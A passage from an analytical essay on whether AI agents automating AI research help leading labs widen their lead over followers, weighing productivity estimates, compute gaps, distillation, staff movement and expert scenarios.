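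They then compare this threshold with experience. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear positive effect on engineers' output. That is a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. On this evidence the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but they expect the effect of each point to be growing.

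An average over a year and a half could also hide a recent change. Anthropic staff reported about 12-fold gains in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An engineer who works twice as fast doesn't double a company's research, because much of that research consists of waiting for experiments. If research did double, it would pass the threshold as long as the newer model were less than about 4.5 points better. Even though the real gain is smaller, it seems unsafe to assume that 9% describes the present.

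If the loop passed the threshold, the lag could stay at four months while the gap in capability grew without limit, because the leader would reach every level first and move faster from there. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could then become large differences in capability.

OpenAI gives a more cautious account of its own progress. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a held-out dataset. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8, and the decline sped up sharply during 2026. OpenAI credits this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part" to automation. For its newest models, however, it says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining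 advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

OpenAI's explanation covers one stage of training at one company, and METR's 80% covers a broad index at another, so the two may not conflict. Thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured the loss. If OpenAI's explanation is right, agents haven't yet raised its pace by much, and followers could still gain more from know-how becoming easier to acquire than OpenAI gains from agents.

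### Who can use the best agents

In practice, the leaders have better agents and get them earlier, whereas the simple model gives both sides the same agents. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that frontier companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. The three models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased when METR published its findings in November, and the first had finished training in July.

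The head start may matter a good deal if agents keep improving quickly. On the experiment-choosing tasks in *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier doubled about every three months. At that rate, a follower whose agents were four months behind would need about two and a half times as much computing to make the same progress. This estimate applies only to small tasks with a clear score, and the trend is less than a year old. The follower's disadvantage would also vary by task, as the uneven results of open-weight Kimi K3 showed.

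Leaders can also refuse to help followers. Anthropic already limits what Claude Fable 5 will do on frontier AI research. Leaders could go further and keep their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US government help companies stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models. Such rules might make leaders warier of selling to followers.

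A leader that withholds its best agent gives up revenue, and its rivals may sell something nearly as good. Followers can also use at least the open-weight models already released, since nobody can withdraw a file that people have downloaded. Followers will most likely work with agents that are several months old but still far better than none.

### Compute when craft is cheap

Agents speed up a follower's craft less than they speed up its engineers' work, because craft also includes waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose that people's work takes two of the three months of craft and computing takes the third. An agent that does the people's work ten times faster cuts the total to 1.2 months, and one that does it a hundred times faster cuts the total to only about 1.02 months. After that, only more chips will help. OpenAI likewise expects computing power to matter more in its own research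 as other bottlenecks shrink.

Leading developers have much more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage over them was larger. Most of this computing goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments the rest, and they report similar proportions for Chinese companies. The leaders' extra computing matters because agents make up for weaker judgement by running more experiments.

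OpenAI's experience in August suggests that even a leading developer has more experiments to run than its chips can handle. After new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the computing power allocated to that work fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Running the agents takes chips too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A follower with few chips has to choose between running agents and running the experiments they propose.

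Some know-how is also more useful to a company with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. A follower that reproduced a leader's method perfectly but used it on a smaller model would therefore gain less.

However, followers have repeatedly matched earlier frontier models with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it labels this figure speculative. It estimates that Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scored 150.

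### Other ways that followers catch up

Ordinary progress in algorithms explains only part of that eleven-fold saving. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of this progress, which range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small-scale pretraining to 10 a year for all stages of development together. Over the five and a half months between the two models, these rates would produce a 1.2- to 3-fold saving, leaving a factor of roughly four to nine unexplained. Some of that may be error in the estimates, and some may reflect choices OpenAI made for reasons other than efficiency. The rest must come from other things that help followers, and agents are only one candidate.

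Distillation is probably the largest of the others. A follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which lets it skip part of the work of finding good data. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that this reduces the computing needed several-fold across a broad set of skills, and by more on narrow ones. Distillation doesn't take much data. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling its models.

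Distillation has limits that craft doesn't. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, which could be one reason open-weight models trail by more on cyber tasks than on the general index. A leader can also block distillation by keeping its best models private, since a follower can't distil a model it can't use. The follower's own agents would then matter more.

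Staff take know-how with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leaders, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for a junior researcher at DeepSeek. Publication also helps both sides, because leaders study the papers and open models that followers release.

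Followers could already catch up quickly before agents were much use. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because rivals put a lot of effort into something once a breakthrough shows it is possible. A four-month lag alone is therefore little evidence about the effect of agents. Useful evidence would be a lag that shortened after followers adopted better agents, while their access to leaders' outputs and staff stayed the same, but no one has published such a comparison.

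### Arguments over the lead

The strongest claim about falling barriers comes from Eric Drexler, who has written for decades on the consequences of new technology. In AI Prospects' *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he argues that automation makes implementation much easier, and he expects joining many components into one working system to take days instead of months of expert labour. Followers should benefit most, since combining known components is most of what they do. But Drexler also writes that the teams already working on the next advance are best placed to make it, because they learn which designs hold up under pressure. This knowledge is a form of tacit know-how, and it favours the leaders.

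Epoch AI's essay describes how knowledge spills over to followers but doubts that this is enough for them to catch up. If a trick helps both sides equally, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power still has a tenfold disadvantage. The essay concludes that distillation probably narrows the disadvantage several-fold without removing it, and that companies with so much less computing power probably can't compete fully at the frontier. It considers the effect of agents uncertain, but says they could widen the gap because leaders can run more of the best ones. Its argument depends on the compute gap staying near tenfold, which Epoch AI acknowledges could change if Chinese companies rent more chips abroad or China's own chip production catches up.

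Others expect automation to help mainly the companies that are already ahead. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that agents would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, almost entirely out of public view. Fist and colleagues warn that this could create a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Ball also raises the main objection, diminishing returns. He cites a rule of thumb that a model needs ten times the computing to go from 90% reliability to 99%, and ten times more to reach 99.9%. If leaders run into such limits first, followers catch up because the frontier slows down.

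The newsletter Interconnects AI takes a middle position. It predicts that closed models will keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models will always be catching up, but that open models will stay close in coding, where public code and automatic checks supply plenty of training material. Coding is also the skill that research agents need most. If Interconnects AI is right, followers could have good agents for rebuilding tacit know-how even while their general models trail.

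The CSET workshop, held in July 2025, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and they did not agree on how far automation would speed up research. Toner and colleagues describe four ways it could go, and each would have a different effect on the leaders' lead:

- Agents automate more and more of the work, and the gains compound. The leader's pace keeps rising, so the gap grows even if the lag in months doesn't.
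- Agents automate more and more of the work, but the gains don't compound and capabilities level off. The leader's pace falls, and followers close the gap however slowly they work.
- Agents speed up some tasks, and the rest hold everything back. The leader gains modestly, and cheaper craft could be worth more to a follower.
- Agents take over existing tasks, and progress keeps demanding new kinds of human contribution. Leaders meet these first, so there is always some fresh know-how that nobody has written down.

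Toner and colleagues expect new data to do little to settle the matter, because each side can explain away evidence against it. People who expect slow progress can say that agents have so far automated only the tasks that are easy to specify, while people who expect fast progress can blame an apparent bottleneck on a fault in the software around the model. METR's findings are stronger evidence than the workshop had, but they cover one company and can be explained away in the same ways. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times and wasn't confident.

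Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the material commercially sensitive, so his explanation is partly self-interested. But if he is right, some of what makes Anthropic faster is already written down clearly enough to help a rival, and secrecy now protects it more than the difficulty of putting it into words does.
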